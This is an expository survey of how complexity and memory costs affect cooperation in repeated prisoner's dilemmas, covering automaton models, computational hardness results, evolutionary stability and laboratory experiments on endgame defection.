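The first threshold is zero because any positive cost per state, λ, limits the size of the machines. A player can always switch to constant defection, which has one state and earns at least −3. Since nobody can average more than 5, a machine with more than 1 + 8/λ states is never worthwhile. If λ = 0.1, the limit is 81 states. Only finitely many machines fit within the limit, but the folk theorem allows infinitely many equilibrium payoffs, so some of those payoffs must no longer be possible in equilibrium.

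Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the lower bounds on the last two thresholds are exact whenever 2P ≤ R + S, which holds for the standard payoffs. They tested this on five sets of payoffs, checking every pair of machines with up to two states and some with three. They leave open the general case, where machines can be any size.

With the standard payoffs, their results and the diagonal structure determine both values. A player with n states must average at least −3 + (n − 1)λ, or constant defection would be better. Suppose λ is above 2. With four or more states, both players would have to average more than 3, which is impossible. With three states, both would have to average more than 1. In a cycle of at most three rounds, only constant mutual cooperation achieves this, and it fails when λ is above 2. With two states, the only candidates besides constant mutual cooperation are the two kinds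 of alternation. Alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection fails at any λ, and taking turns defecting fails when λ is above 1. So λ₄ is exactly 2.

A similar argument gives λ₃ = 1. In a semi-perfect equilibrium with turn-taking, the players' averages add up to 0. If λ is above 1, then with four or more states both players would need to average more than 0, which is impossible. With three states, both would need to average more than −1, but in a three-round cycle one of them averages only −1.67. The remaining case, two states with equal turns, also fails when λ is above 1.

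These costs are large compared with the 6 points per round that players gain by cooperating instead of defecting, so cooperation does not require states to be nearly free, provided that the players defect first. This does not show whether a population would ever arrive at such a pair of machines and stay there.

### Why the two cost models disagree about tit-for-tat

A charge for memory can make tit-for-tat an equilibrium, but a charge for states never does. Halpern and Pass study a game with a known last round and Rubinstein studies an infinite one, but that does not explain the different results. In a ten-round game without discounting, where each state costs c points for the whole game, two tit-for-tat players are still not in equilibrium. Either player could switch to always cooperating, earn the same 30 points, and save c by using one fewer state.

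The opening-defection machine, however, can also work in the finite game. Two copies earn 24 points each over ten rounds. A player can earn more only by also defecting in the last round, which raises the total to 26 but takes nine states instead of two. Always defecting saves one state but earns only 10 points. The pair is therefore an equilibrium if the cost per state, c, is between 2/7 and 14. Like a memory charge, a state cost can prevent players from counting to the last round.

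The models give different results because Rubinstein's automata have to store the other player's last move in a state, whereas in Halpern and Pass's model it arrives as a signal that needs no state. If Rubinstein's automata could also base their moves on the latest signal, tit-for-tat would need only as many states as always cooperating, and a player would no longer save states by giving up the punishment.

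The opening-defection machine has the opposite problem. Its next move depends on its own last move as well as the other player's, so a charge for memory applies to it. A memoryless machine can make the same moves without the charge by defecting when there is no signal, as in round 1, and cooperating after any signal. Each player would switch to the memoryless machine, and cooperation would then be open to exploitation.

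| Both players use | Memory charge, last move free to read | Charge for every state |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Equilibrium if the charge is high enough and the other conditions hold | Not an equilibrium |
| Grim trigger | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| Defect once, then cooperate, and return to the opening after a defection | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium if the charge is not too high |
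| Always defect | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In most laboratory games, a screen displays the other player's last move, so Halpern and Pass's way of counting fits these games better than Rubinstein's. But reacting to the move may still take effort, which Banks and Sundaram's measure counts, and any cost of reacting would again eliminate the tit-for-tat equilibrium.

The two models also predict different behavior in the first round. Players in the tit-for-tat equilibrium cooperate from the start. If reacting has a cost but players can still reach cooperation through an opening punishment, they should defect first and cooperate afterwards.

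## Whether players can find and keep to such an equilibrium

In these models, running a machine lowers a player's payoff, but choosing one does not. Players start with best replies to each other, however hard those are to find. An equilibrium explains cooperation more convincingly if people could find it, would carry out the punishments that support it, and have some reason to reach it when mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

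### Finding a best reply

A player can easily find a best reply to a single known automaton. The player can draw a map with a point for each of the opponent's states and an arrow for each move the player could make there. Each arrow leads to the opponent's next state and is labeled with the payoff for that round. In an infinite game without discounting, a best reply is to go to the loop with the highest average payoff and stay there, as Muhammad and Joseph show in one of their proofs.

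Tit-for-tat's map has two points and three loops. Cooperating in every round averages 3, alternating between the two moves averages 0, and defecting in every round averages −3. If the players know the number of rounds, they can instead work backwards from the last one, comparing the two moves for each of tit-for-tat's two states in each round, so a ten-round game takes 20 comparisons.

The map grows quickly when a player has to keep track of several machines. Ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion possible combinations of states. Gilboa showed in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (1988) that finding a best reply takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is difficult otherwise. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

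Uncertainty about one opponent has a similar effect, because the player must allow for every automaton the opponent might be using. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that finding a best reply to a random mix of automata cannot be done in polynomial time, and neither can checking whether a given automaton is a best reply. Both can be done in polynomial time if the number of automata in the mix is known in advance.

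Players may have difficulty finding the cooperative equilibria under large caps, which exist only because players choose their machines at random. With business cards of ten moves, each player faces 1,024 possible cards. A theorist can prove that following the procedure is best, but a player who had to discover this by searching would have a much harder task than one facing tit-for-tat.

A player who knows nothing about the opponent's machine may need a very long time to learn it. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the player has made a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the player defects. With n states, the sequence has n − 1 moves, and for any search method there is some sequence that it won't find in the first 2^(n−1) rounds. A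 lock with 21 states can therefore hold a player to −3 or less per round for over a million rounds, although the right sequence would lead to 5 in every round after it. Tit-for-tat is much easier to learn about, because defecting once and then cooperating again shows how it reacts and loses the player only 6 points.

### Strategies with no computable best reply

Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton. A Turing machine can always find this reply, but an automaton may not be able to. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved that allowing players to use any Turing machine does not remove this mismatch. In many repeated games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma, a Turing machine can play strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best reply.

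Vicki Knoblauch had proved a similar result for average payoffs in 1994. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) explains the kind of trap that can produce such results. One version, with the standard payoffs, works as follows.

The opponent's strategy uses a list of all computer programs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round 2^i, the opponent treats the player's move as an answer about what program i does when run on its own number. Cooperating is correct if the program stops and outputs 0, and defecting is correct if it stops with any other output. If the program never stops, either move is acceptable. The opponent runs the programs a little further each round and cooperates until it finds a wrong answer, after which it defects forever.

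The questions are too rare to affect the average, so a player who answers them all correctly and otherwise defects averages 5. Correct answers exist, but by a standard theorem of computability theory, no program can give all of them. Any program playing against this opponent is therefore wrong about some program that does stop. The opponent eventually finds the mistake, and the player's average falls to −3 at best.

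Fortnow and Whang proved a stronger result, for an opponent whose strategy runs in polynomial time. With payoffs between 0 and 4, no program playing against it comes within a point of the best possible average, even after a grace period in which mistakes don't count. Dargaj and Simonsen found that, with average payoffs, such strategies exist in every two-player game where one player's moves can change the most the other can earn. This includes the prisoner's dilemma but not rock-paper-scissors, where every move has a reply that wins.

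These theorems barely weaken the explanation of cooperation when the number of rounds is known. A player who knows the opponent's program can always compute a best reply by trying every sequence of N moves. In the infinite game with a fixed discount factor, the player can get as close as they like to a best reply by searching far enough ahead, because later rounds add little to the total payoff.

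The search may still take far too long, because there are 1,024 possible sequences of moves for ten rounds and about 10^30 for a hundred. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and Tang (2015) studied opponents whose strategies run in polynomial time. Deciding whether any reply can earn at least a given amount against them in N rounds is, in general, NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But these are worst cases, and people who play tit-for-tat aren't trying to make the other player's problem hard.

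### Getting by with less memory than the opponent

Finding a best reply is easier if the player can ignore most of the history. *Should I remember more than you?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, 2010) considers opponents who act only on some summary of past moves. In an infinite game with discounting, a player can reply optimally using the same summary if each new summary depends only on the previous one and the latest moves. Tit-for-tat meets this condition because its summary is the last round.

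Lin, Tang and colleagues found that in an infinitely repeated game, a strategy that looks back k rounds always has a best reply that also looks back k rounds. When the game has a known last round, the best reply may need to look back more than any fixed number of rounds. For example, the best reply to tit-for-tat has to count to the last round.

In some games, a player can remember even less than the opponent. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) showed this in *Can I afford to remember less than you?* for opponents who react only to the player's recent moves. The Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025) explains that the game must also be additive, such as the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. If the opponent looks back one round, the player needs no memory.

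The reason is simple in the case of tit-for-tat. Suppose a player cooperates in a share q of the rounds. Tit-for-tat copies those moves one round later, so in the long run it also cooperates in a share q. Compared with mutual defection, the player loses 2 points for each round of cooperating and gains 8 for each round in which the opponent cooperates. The average is therefore

−3 − 2q + 8q = −3 + 6q.

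The order of the moves makes no difference. The average is highest when q = 1, so the player can always cooperate. Checking this only requires comparing always cooperating, which averages 3, with always defecting, which averages −3. The calculation leaves out discounting and has no last round, so it doesn't remove the need to count rounds in a finite game.

### Computing a whole equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium means finding a best reply for every player at once. The folk theorem makes this easier for two players, who can choose any pattern of play it allows and threaten to punish departures from it. Littman and Stone turned this idea into a polynomial-time algorithm in 2005 (Littman 2012, *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*).

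Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2008) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that no fast general method can find an equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players, unless a large class of apparently hard problems is easy. They add a third player to an ordinary two-player game. This player can earn more than 0 whenever one of the other two could gain by changing strategy. In every equilibrium of the repeated game, the other two must hold the third player to 0, so they have to play an equilibrium of the original game. Finding an equilibrium of the repeated game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of the original game, and nobody has a fast general method for that. The result also holds for approximate equilibria.

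Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute its significance. Borgs and colleagues require that no other strategy do better, even one that would take far too long to compute, and they give players no private memory. Halpern and colleagues consider only polynomial-time programs and let them store private information. They show how to find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time if secure public-key encryption exists.

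In this equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of moves. If one of them departs from it, the others use their moves as 0s and 1s to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to coordinate the punishment. The punished player sees all their moves but can't decode them in time to gain much. As with Zemel's messages, this works because the opponent has limited computing power.

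None of this makes the two-player prisoner's dilemma hard, since each player can punish the other simply by defecting.

### Whether players would carry out the punishment

Suppose that two players use tit-for-tat in an indefinitely repeated game, and Row defects once by mistake. If Column retaliates and both then continue with tit-for-tat, Column gets 5 and −5 in turn:

5 − 5δ + 5δ² − 5δ³ + … = 5/(1 + δ).

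If Column ignores the mistake and cooperates, both return to cooperation at once, and Column gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Forgiving is better when 3(1 + δ) > 5(1 − δ), or δ > 1/4. With δ = 0.9, Column gets 30 by forgiving and about 2.6 by retaliating. But tit-for-tat deters the first defection only if δ is at least 1/4, so it is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/4.

The result is similar in a finite game. With m rounds left and no discounting, Column gets 3m by forgiving. If Column retaliates, it gets 5 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. Retaliating is better only in the last round, when Column would gain by defecting whatever Row had done.

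Charging for memory doesn't make the threat any more credible, because Column can forgive by switching to always cooperating, which needs no memory. Some other strategies, such as win-stay, lose-shift, have credible punishments but need memory. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both players defect once after a stray defection and then go back to cooperating. Neither wants to skip the punishment, because cooperating while the other defects earns −5 instead of −3. The first defection gains 2 and loses 6 a round later, so the strategy works if δ is at least 1/3. But players must remember their own last move, so if memory has a cost, they could make the same moves without that cost by always cooperating.

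One reply is that a Nash equilibrium only has to describe play without mistakes, in which nobody has to retaliate. This is reasonable for players who commit to a machine before the game and can't change it, but a person who can reconsider after every round has made no such commitment.

### Ruling out empty threats in machine games

Sequential equilibrium rules out empty threats by requiring a strategy to remain optimal, given the player's beliefs, at every point where the player may have to act. To apply this to machine games, Halpern and Pass assume that a player knows only what the machine's current state reveals, so the player's choice of machine also determines what the player forgets.

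A machine passes Halpern and Pass's test if the player could not gain in any state by switching to a different machine from then on. The player needs beliefs about what happened before each state, including states the machine never enters in normal play. For those states, Halpern and Pass imagine that machines make occasional errors and let the chance of an error shrink to zero.

In the interim version of the test, the player may switch to any permitted machine. In the ex ante version, the player may switch only to a machine with the same complexity as the original on inputs that don't lead to the state in question.

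In one of their examples, a player receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A simple machine earns 2 after a 0 and 4 after a 1, so it averages 3. A more complex machine earns 3 after a 0 and 4 after a 1, but its complexity lowers the payoff by 0.75 whatever the input, so it averages 2.75. The simple machine passes the ex ante test because it has the higher average. But it fails the interim test, because a player who has already received a 0 would prefer the complex machine, which earns 2.25 instead of 2. The two tests give the same result if complexity depends only on what the machine does with the input it actually gets, as running time does.

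Halpern and Pass prove that if every state has a cost, every Nash equilibrium passes the ex ante test. Players don't keep states they never use, so there are no unused threats that could be empty. But the test doesn't cover every situation in which a player might have to punish. For example, the machine that opens with a defection punishes the other player by returning to its opening state. In normal play it is in that state only in round 1, so under the test, a player in that state is taken to believe it is round 1. The test doesn't show whether the player would want to punish a defection in round 6.

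Tit-for-tat does less well when only memory has a cost, because its reaction to a defection never occurs in normal play. If errors are about equally likely in every round of a ten-round game, a player who sees a defection should expect several more rounds and would gain by cooperating. Tit-for-tat then fails both versions of the test.

An empty threat can sometimes be part of an equilibrium if the player making it doesn't observe the other player's move. In another example from Halpern and Pass, Alice chooses c or d, and then Bob chooses c or d. Bob plans to choose d whatever Alice does, although he would prefer c if he saw her choose c. Ordinary sequential equilibrium rules this plan out. But if Bob's machine never reads Alice's move, it has no state in which he learns that she chose c, so he never has a reason to reconsider. Tit-for-tat can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to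 read the other player's move.

In their work on the folk theorem, Halpern and colleagues use a stricter test, computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. After every history, and whatever the players' memories contain, no polynomial-time program may earn a player over ε more than the prescribed program does. The test has to cover every possible content of memory because a program that deviates could have overwritten its own memory. It applies to a sequence of increasingly large games because "polynomial time" has no meaning for a single game of fixed size.

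Their strategies pass this test because they punish for a limited number of rounds and then return to the agreed sequence. If the players are patient, none of them can then gain more than ε by refusing to punish. The players also choose new encryption keys for each punishment, because once a public key has appeared, some program happens to contain the matching secret key, and a player who switched to that program could predict the rest of the punishment.

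Tit-for-tat still fails when a small gain from deviating is allowed, because very patient players average close to 0 by retaliating and 3 by forgiving.

*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) also defines versions of Nash and sequential equilibrium for players with limited computing power in a fixed finite game. It proves that every equilibrium of the ordinary game corresponds to one of these, so these limits don't eliminate mutual defection.

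### Why players would end up cooperating

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium whether the model reduces players' payoffs for using memory or for using states, but players don't need much confidence in each other to prefer tit-for-tat. In ten rounds without discounting, the two strategies earn the following amounts.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | −32 |
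| **Always defect** | −22 | −30 |

Compared with always defecting, tit-for-tat loses 2 points against a defector and gains 52 against another tit-for-tat player. If these are the only two strategies and tit-for-tat has no cost, a player should choose it if the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player is above 1 in 27. For N rounds, the threshold is 1/(3(N − 1)), or about 1 in 300 when N = 100. So mutual defection is a fragile equilibrium in long games, although this comparison leaves out players who count to the last round.

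In evolutionary models, which don't rely on beliefs, each member of a large population has a fixed machine and plays against randomly chosen opponents. The machines that do best become more common. Muhammad and Joseph summarise three results about automata in such populations, which at first seem hard to reconcile.

Binmore and Samuelson (1992) used a machine's number of states only to break ties between machines with equal payoffs. They found that a stable population must reach the outcome with the highest combined payoff, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation. Cooper (1996) instead subtracted a small amount from the average payoff for each state. Almost any outcome between mutual defection and mutual cooperation could then be neutrally stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers with a different machine cannot do better than the existing population. Van Veelen and García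 (2019) extended Cooper's result to discounted payoffs. They also proved that, when a population always defects, all newcomers need to exceed the same minimum share of the population to spread, whichever machine they use.

A calculation with the standard payoffs shows why it matters whether the cost only breaks ties. Suppose that a share x of a defecting population switches to tit-for-tat, and that each state costs λ per round. Without discounting, the first round doesn't affect the average, and the two groups earn

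- tit-for-tat: −3 + 6x − 2λ
- always defect: −3 − λ.

Tit-for-tat does better than always defecting if its share of the population is greater than λ/6, or about 1.7% when λ is 0.1. No other machine can succeed with a smaller share, because always cooperating does worse than always defecting at any share, and all other machines need at least two states and can't average more than 3 with their own kind. But if the number of states only breaks ties, tit-for-tat does better however small its share, so a defecting population isn't stable.

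A cooperative population can also be neutrally stable. For example, a population of machines that defect first and then cooperate is neutrally stable when λ is below 2, because no newcomer does better than the existing machines.

Some newcomers do equally well, however. A machine that defects once and then cooperates whatever happens also has two states and averages 3. It can become more common by chance, and defectors average 5 against it, compared with 1 against the original machine. If it makes up a share y of the population, always defecting does better than both cooperative machines when

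1 + 4y − λ > 3 − 2λ,

which means that y is greater than (2 − λ)/4. With λ = 0.1, this happens when y passes 47.5%. Cooper's result and the indirect invasions that van Veelen and García describe are therefore compatible, because neutral stability protects a population from newcomers who would do better immediately, but not from gradual changes that prepare the way for others.

Lesigang and colleagues simulated players who imitate successful strategies, and found that the time a population spent cooperating depended on both how often each equilibrium arose and how long it lasted. Their game had three moves, one of them moderately cooperative, and no complexity costs. Equilibria in which players used only a few of the moves against each other tended to arise more often and last longer. This doesn't by itself favour cooperation, because full cooperation and full defection each use only one move.

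## How people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in experiments

In laboratory games with a known end, people usually learn to cooperate in the early rounds and defect in the last few. With practice, they start defecting earlier. An explanation of cooperation therefore has to account for both the long stretch of cooperation and its breakdown shortly before the end. Two players whose payoffs fall when they use memory, and who both use tit-for-tat, would not show this breakdown, because they would cooperate in every round, including the last.

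### Tournaments between programs

Halpern and Pass cite a 1984 book by Robert Axelrod for their claim that people often cooperate throughout the game. Axelrod is best known for tournaments in which people submitted computer programs that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Tit-for-tat did extremely well in these tournaments.

We can learn little about the cost of memory from a tournament of this kind, because the computer does the remembering during the game. Once it is written, a program that counts rounds takes its programmer no more effort than tit-for-tat. A program's score also depends on which programs other people entered, and a strategy can score highly without being a best reply to itself.

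Axelrod's work has another limitation as evidence about the finite game. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to restrictions on the strategies it included. With those strategies, the game had many equilibria in pure cooperation and none in pure defection. In Nachbar's new simulations, which kept the equilibria of the finite game, cooperation eventually died out, although partial cooperation could last a long time first. A short list of strategies, like a cap on their size, can create cooperative equilibria by excluding strategies that would undermine them.

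### Learning when to stop

An experiment on how people play a finite repeated game has to let them play it many times. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 ten-round games each, changing opponents after every game. In each round, both players earned 60 pfennigs if they cooperated and 10 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 145 and the cooperator lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their moves and their guesses about the opponent's moves over an intercom, and wrote down a reason for each move.

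Selten and Stoecker called a game cooperative if both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and never returned to cooperation after the first defection. Of the 18 pairs, 4 played their third game this way and 16 played their thirteenth this way. Over the last five games, 96% of games were cooperative.

By then cooperation was ending earlier. The average round in which students intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, counting a student who didn't intend to defect at all as 11. The students played in six separate groups, and the average fell in all six, but at very different speeds. By the end it had fallen to 5.5 in one group and only to 9.0 in another.

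These figures are partly reconstructed. In 198 of 621 cases the opponent defected first, so nobody could see when the student would have defected. Selten and Stoecker then relied on the student's written reasons or, where those didn't help, estimated the timing from what the student had expected and done before.

They explained the shift as a series of small adjustments. Students whose opponents defected before them, or in the same round, sometimes planned to defect one round earlier in the next game. Students who defected first sometimes waited one round longer, since they might have stopped cooperating too soon. Only 21 of 585 observed reactions went in the opposite direction from this rule. Three students instead planned to cooperate to the end unless the opponent defected.

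### Two kinds of learning at once

Later experiments seemed to contradict this result. Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that the first defection came later with experience. To find out why, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed the raw data of five experiments with 340 participants. These were Andreoni and Miller's experiment and those by Cooper and colleagues (1996), Dal Bó (2005), Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), and Friedman and Oprea (2012). The table compares the first and last games that people played in some of the treatments in these experiments.

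| Experiment | Rounds per game | Cooperation in round 1 (%) | Cooperation in the last round (%) | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó, higher temptation | 4 | 44 → 32 | 25 → 8 | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Friedman and Oprea, highest temptation | 8 | 43 → 67 | 23 → 3 | 2.3 → 3.5 |
| Friedman and Oprea, lowest temptation | 8 | 50 → 87 | 30 → 23 | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 36 → 86 | 14 → 0 | 1.5 → 5.5 |
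| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 61 → 93 | 22 → 7 | 3.2 → 7.4 |
| Cooper and colleagues (two games only) | 10 | 60 → 67 | 20 → 27 | 4.6 → 5.5 |

As people gained experience with the longer games, they cooperated more at the start and nearly always less at the end. On average, they first defected later, which looks like the opposite of what backward induction predicts.

Embrey and colleagues found that the average round of first defection reflects two kinds of learning. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on what the paper calls a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a planned round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defect for the rest of the game. In games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players in the five experiments made moves consistent with such a strategy in their first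 game. By the last game, between 50% and 90% did, depending on the treatment. As players stop making stray early defections, the average first defection moves later, even if the planned round is moving earlier.

Their own experiment had enough repetitions to separate the two. Most of the students played 30 games. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 points and mutual defection 39, but the temptation payoff was 63 and the sucker's payoff 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version. In the easy eight-round game, the average first defection stayed at round 5.3. But among pairs in which both players cooperated in round 1, the average first defection moved earlier, and the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier with every ten games.

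| Treatment | Belief needed (%) | Cooperation in round 1 (%), games 1–15 → 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round (%), games 1–15 → 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19 | 80 → 88 | 9 → 3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41 | 49 → 57 | 8 → 4 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41 | 49 → 45 | 10 → 4 |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100 | 29 → 20 | 4 → 3 |

The "belief needed" is how likely a player must think it is that the opponent uses grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be the better of the two. In terms of the payoffs it is

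(P − S) / [(N − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)].

With the standard payoffs, this equals 1/(3(N − 1)), the same threshold as for tit-for-tat against always defecting. In the difficult four-round game, grim trigger does no better than always defecting even when the other player is certain to play grim trigger, and cooperation in that game fell to 20%.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the belief needed to justify cooperating would be the same in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, there should have been more first-round cooperation in the eight-round game. The difference was not statistically significant. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, which is evidence against explaining cooperation by the difficulty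 of backward induction, one of the computational explanations. But each treatment had only three sessions, and in the second half of the experiment first-round cooperation was 57% in the eight-round game and 45% in the four-round game, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

### A month of games

Thirty games are too few to show where the process ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated a thousand games. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in round 1 could stay above 80%, though cooperation was still slowly declining. In the other three treatments, round 1 cooperation soon fell below 10%.

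Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) observed long-run play directly in their study *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to play twenty ten-round games a day on twenty consecutive weekdays. In each round, players got 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. The 94 people who completed the experiment played about 375 games each.

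On the first day, over 80% of players cooperated in round 1, and cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 fell from game to game. This decline continued for several days. After about day 7, the distribution of the round in which players first defected no longer changed significantly from day to day. Throughout the month, both players cooperated in every round in 15% to 20% of games.

About 60% of the players gradually defected earlier, first in round 10 and then in round 9, 8 or 7. From day 7 on, the other 36 players cooperated for as long as their partner did in at least 80% of their games. These players, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, kept cooperation going but earned significantly less than the rest on every day after the first.

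With these payoffs, a 40% minority of resilient cooperators is enough to stop the unravelling. If the other 60% all defect from round 10, defecting from round 9 is slightly better than joining them, earning 10 points over the last two rounds instead of 9.6. If they all defect from round 9, it is better to defect from round 8. But if they all defect from round 7, the best plan is to wait until round 10, which earns 19.8 points on average over the last five rounds, compared with 19 for defecting from round 6. Waiting is better in this case because the chance of meeting a resilient cooperator is worth more than the chance to defect first.

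The share of resilient players may be higher in this experiment than elsewhere, because the players knew it would last a month and could have worked out that they would meet the same people again, although they never knew whom they were playing. Cooperation also partly recovered at the start of each new day. Cooperation in round 9 was 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before, and cooperation in round 10 was 14 points higher.

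### Asking people for a whole plan

Players' moves reveal only part of their strategies. Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate in every round, and so will two grim-trigger players, so an observer can tell the pairs apart only by seeing how they respond to a defection. When researchers estimate strategies from moves, their results also depend on which strategies they consider. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two teams' analyses of the same treatment. One team estimated that 55% of the players used tit-for-tat, while the other estimated that 90% used strategies from a randomising family called semi-grim.

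Some experimenters ask people for their plan for playing the whole game, usually in games that continue after each round with a fixed probability δ. The online appendix to *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) describes one procedure. People first played in the ordinary way for 20 minutes. They then gave a plan by saying what they would do in round 1 and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. For another 20 minutes they kept choosing their own moves, and between games they could compare their moves with the plan and revise the plan. Finally, the computer played the plan for them in about 15 more games.

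The table shows the last plans people chose before the computer took over. The temptation payoff was 50, the sucker's payoff was 12, mutual defection paid 25, and mutual cooperation paid either 32 or 48.

| δ | Reward | Lowest δ at which grim trigger is an equilibrium | Always defect (%) | Tit-for-tat (%) | Grim trigger (%) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 58 | 6 | 6 | 50 |
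| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 32 | 13 | 36 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 41 | 11 | 5 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 9 | 33 | 39 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.72 | 14 | 42 | 12 | 50 |

These three strategies made up 57% to 80% of the plans people chose, although the questions allowed 32 possible plans. Always defecting was most common where grim trigger could barely sustain cooperation or could not sustain it at all. In other sessions, people could also pick from a menu that included strategies with longer memories, and the same three still made up 62% to 88% of choices.

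Romero and Rosokha let participants set a probability of cooperating, from 0% to 100%, for round 1 and for each result of the previous round, which allows over ten billion strategies. With δ = 0.95, about 30% built exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect, and another 25% came close to one of them. At first, most strategies randomised to some extent, typically after rounds in which only one player had defected, but people moved towards the three simple strategies over time.

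People thus choose simple plans, as any theory with complexity costs would predict, but the particular plans they choose fit the models less well. If grim trigger has a memory cost and tit-for-tat has none, grim trigger should be rare, since the two make the same moves in a cooperative game. Yet across the five treatments in the table, 51 of the 246 people chose tit-for-tat and 49 chose grim trigger. The memory cost may have been hidden because players handed their plans to a computer and didn't have to remember anything. However, when Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated strategies from people's own moves, grim trigger was still much more common than tit-for-tat in both treatments with the higher reward, and much less common when δ was 0.9.

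Assuming a cost for every state of a machine explains people's choices less well. Only one of the 246 people chose the machine that opens with defection, which can remain an equilibrium under such a cost. Only three chose win-stay, lose-shift, whose punishments are credible.

### The memory charge and the observed endgame

In a game played in one sitting, with little or no discounting, the charge must be at least the gain from defecting against a cooperator in the last round. The table gives this gain for the experiments with a known end.

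| Experiment | Gain from defecting in the last round | In money |
|---|---|---|
| Selten and Stoecker | 85 pfennigs | 85 pfennigs |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy | 12 points | 4 to 5 cents |
| Embrey and colleagues, difficult | 36 points | 11 to 16 cents |
| Mao and colleagues | 2 points | about 1 cent |

If keeping count were as unpleasant as losing 5 cents, tit-for-tat would be in equilibrium in the easy eight-round game, and two people who had settled on it would cooperate to the end. But players cooperated in only 3% of last rounds in the second half of the experiment. Embrey and colleagues estimate that tit-for-tat, which doesn't require counting rounds, was the most common strategy in the first game of this treatment. By the end, players had replaced it with strategies that do require counting, because they cooperate until a late round.

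The size of the gain made little difference either. It was three times as large in the difficult games as in the easy ones, so a moderate memory charge could have protected cooperation in the easy games but not the difficult ones. But by the second half, last-round cooperation was between 3% and 4% in all four treatments.

These comparisons don't measure the charge exactly. Keeping count becomes more valuable once some opponents defect before the end, because it also helps a player avoid cooperating with a defector. A small or moderate charge might therefore have sustained tit-for-tat if everybody had started with it. But the players never all did, so an equilibrium that holds only in that case explains their behavior poorly.

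The equilibrium in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff, and only the other player defects in the last round, looks more promising. Some games between a resilient cooperator and an opponent who waited until round 10 must have ended this way. But most players who kept count in Mao and colleagues' experiment did not wait for the last round in every game, and Selten and Stoecker's students on average planned to stop cooperating two or three rounds before the end. Players defected early partly because they did not know their opponent's strategy. A player who was sure of facing tit-for-tat would wait until the last round, but one whose opponent might also plan to defect has a reason to defect first.

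The games with cooperation to the end fit the tit-for-tat equilibrium best, but the players' accounts suggest a different reason for that cooperation. In an exit survey, 38 of Mao and colleagues' 94 players reported that they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did and resisted the temptation to defect first. Since they felt that temptation, they seem to have known when the end was coming and chosen not to use the knowledge. A cost of remembering the round does not explain that choice.

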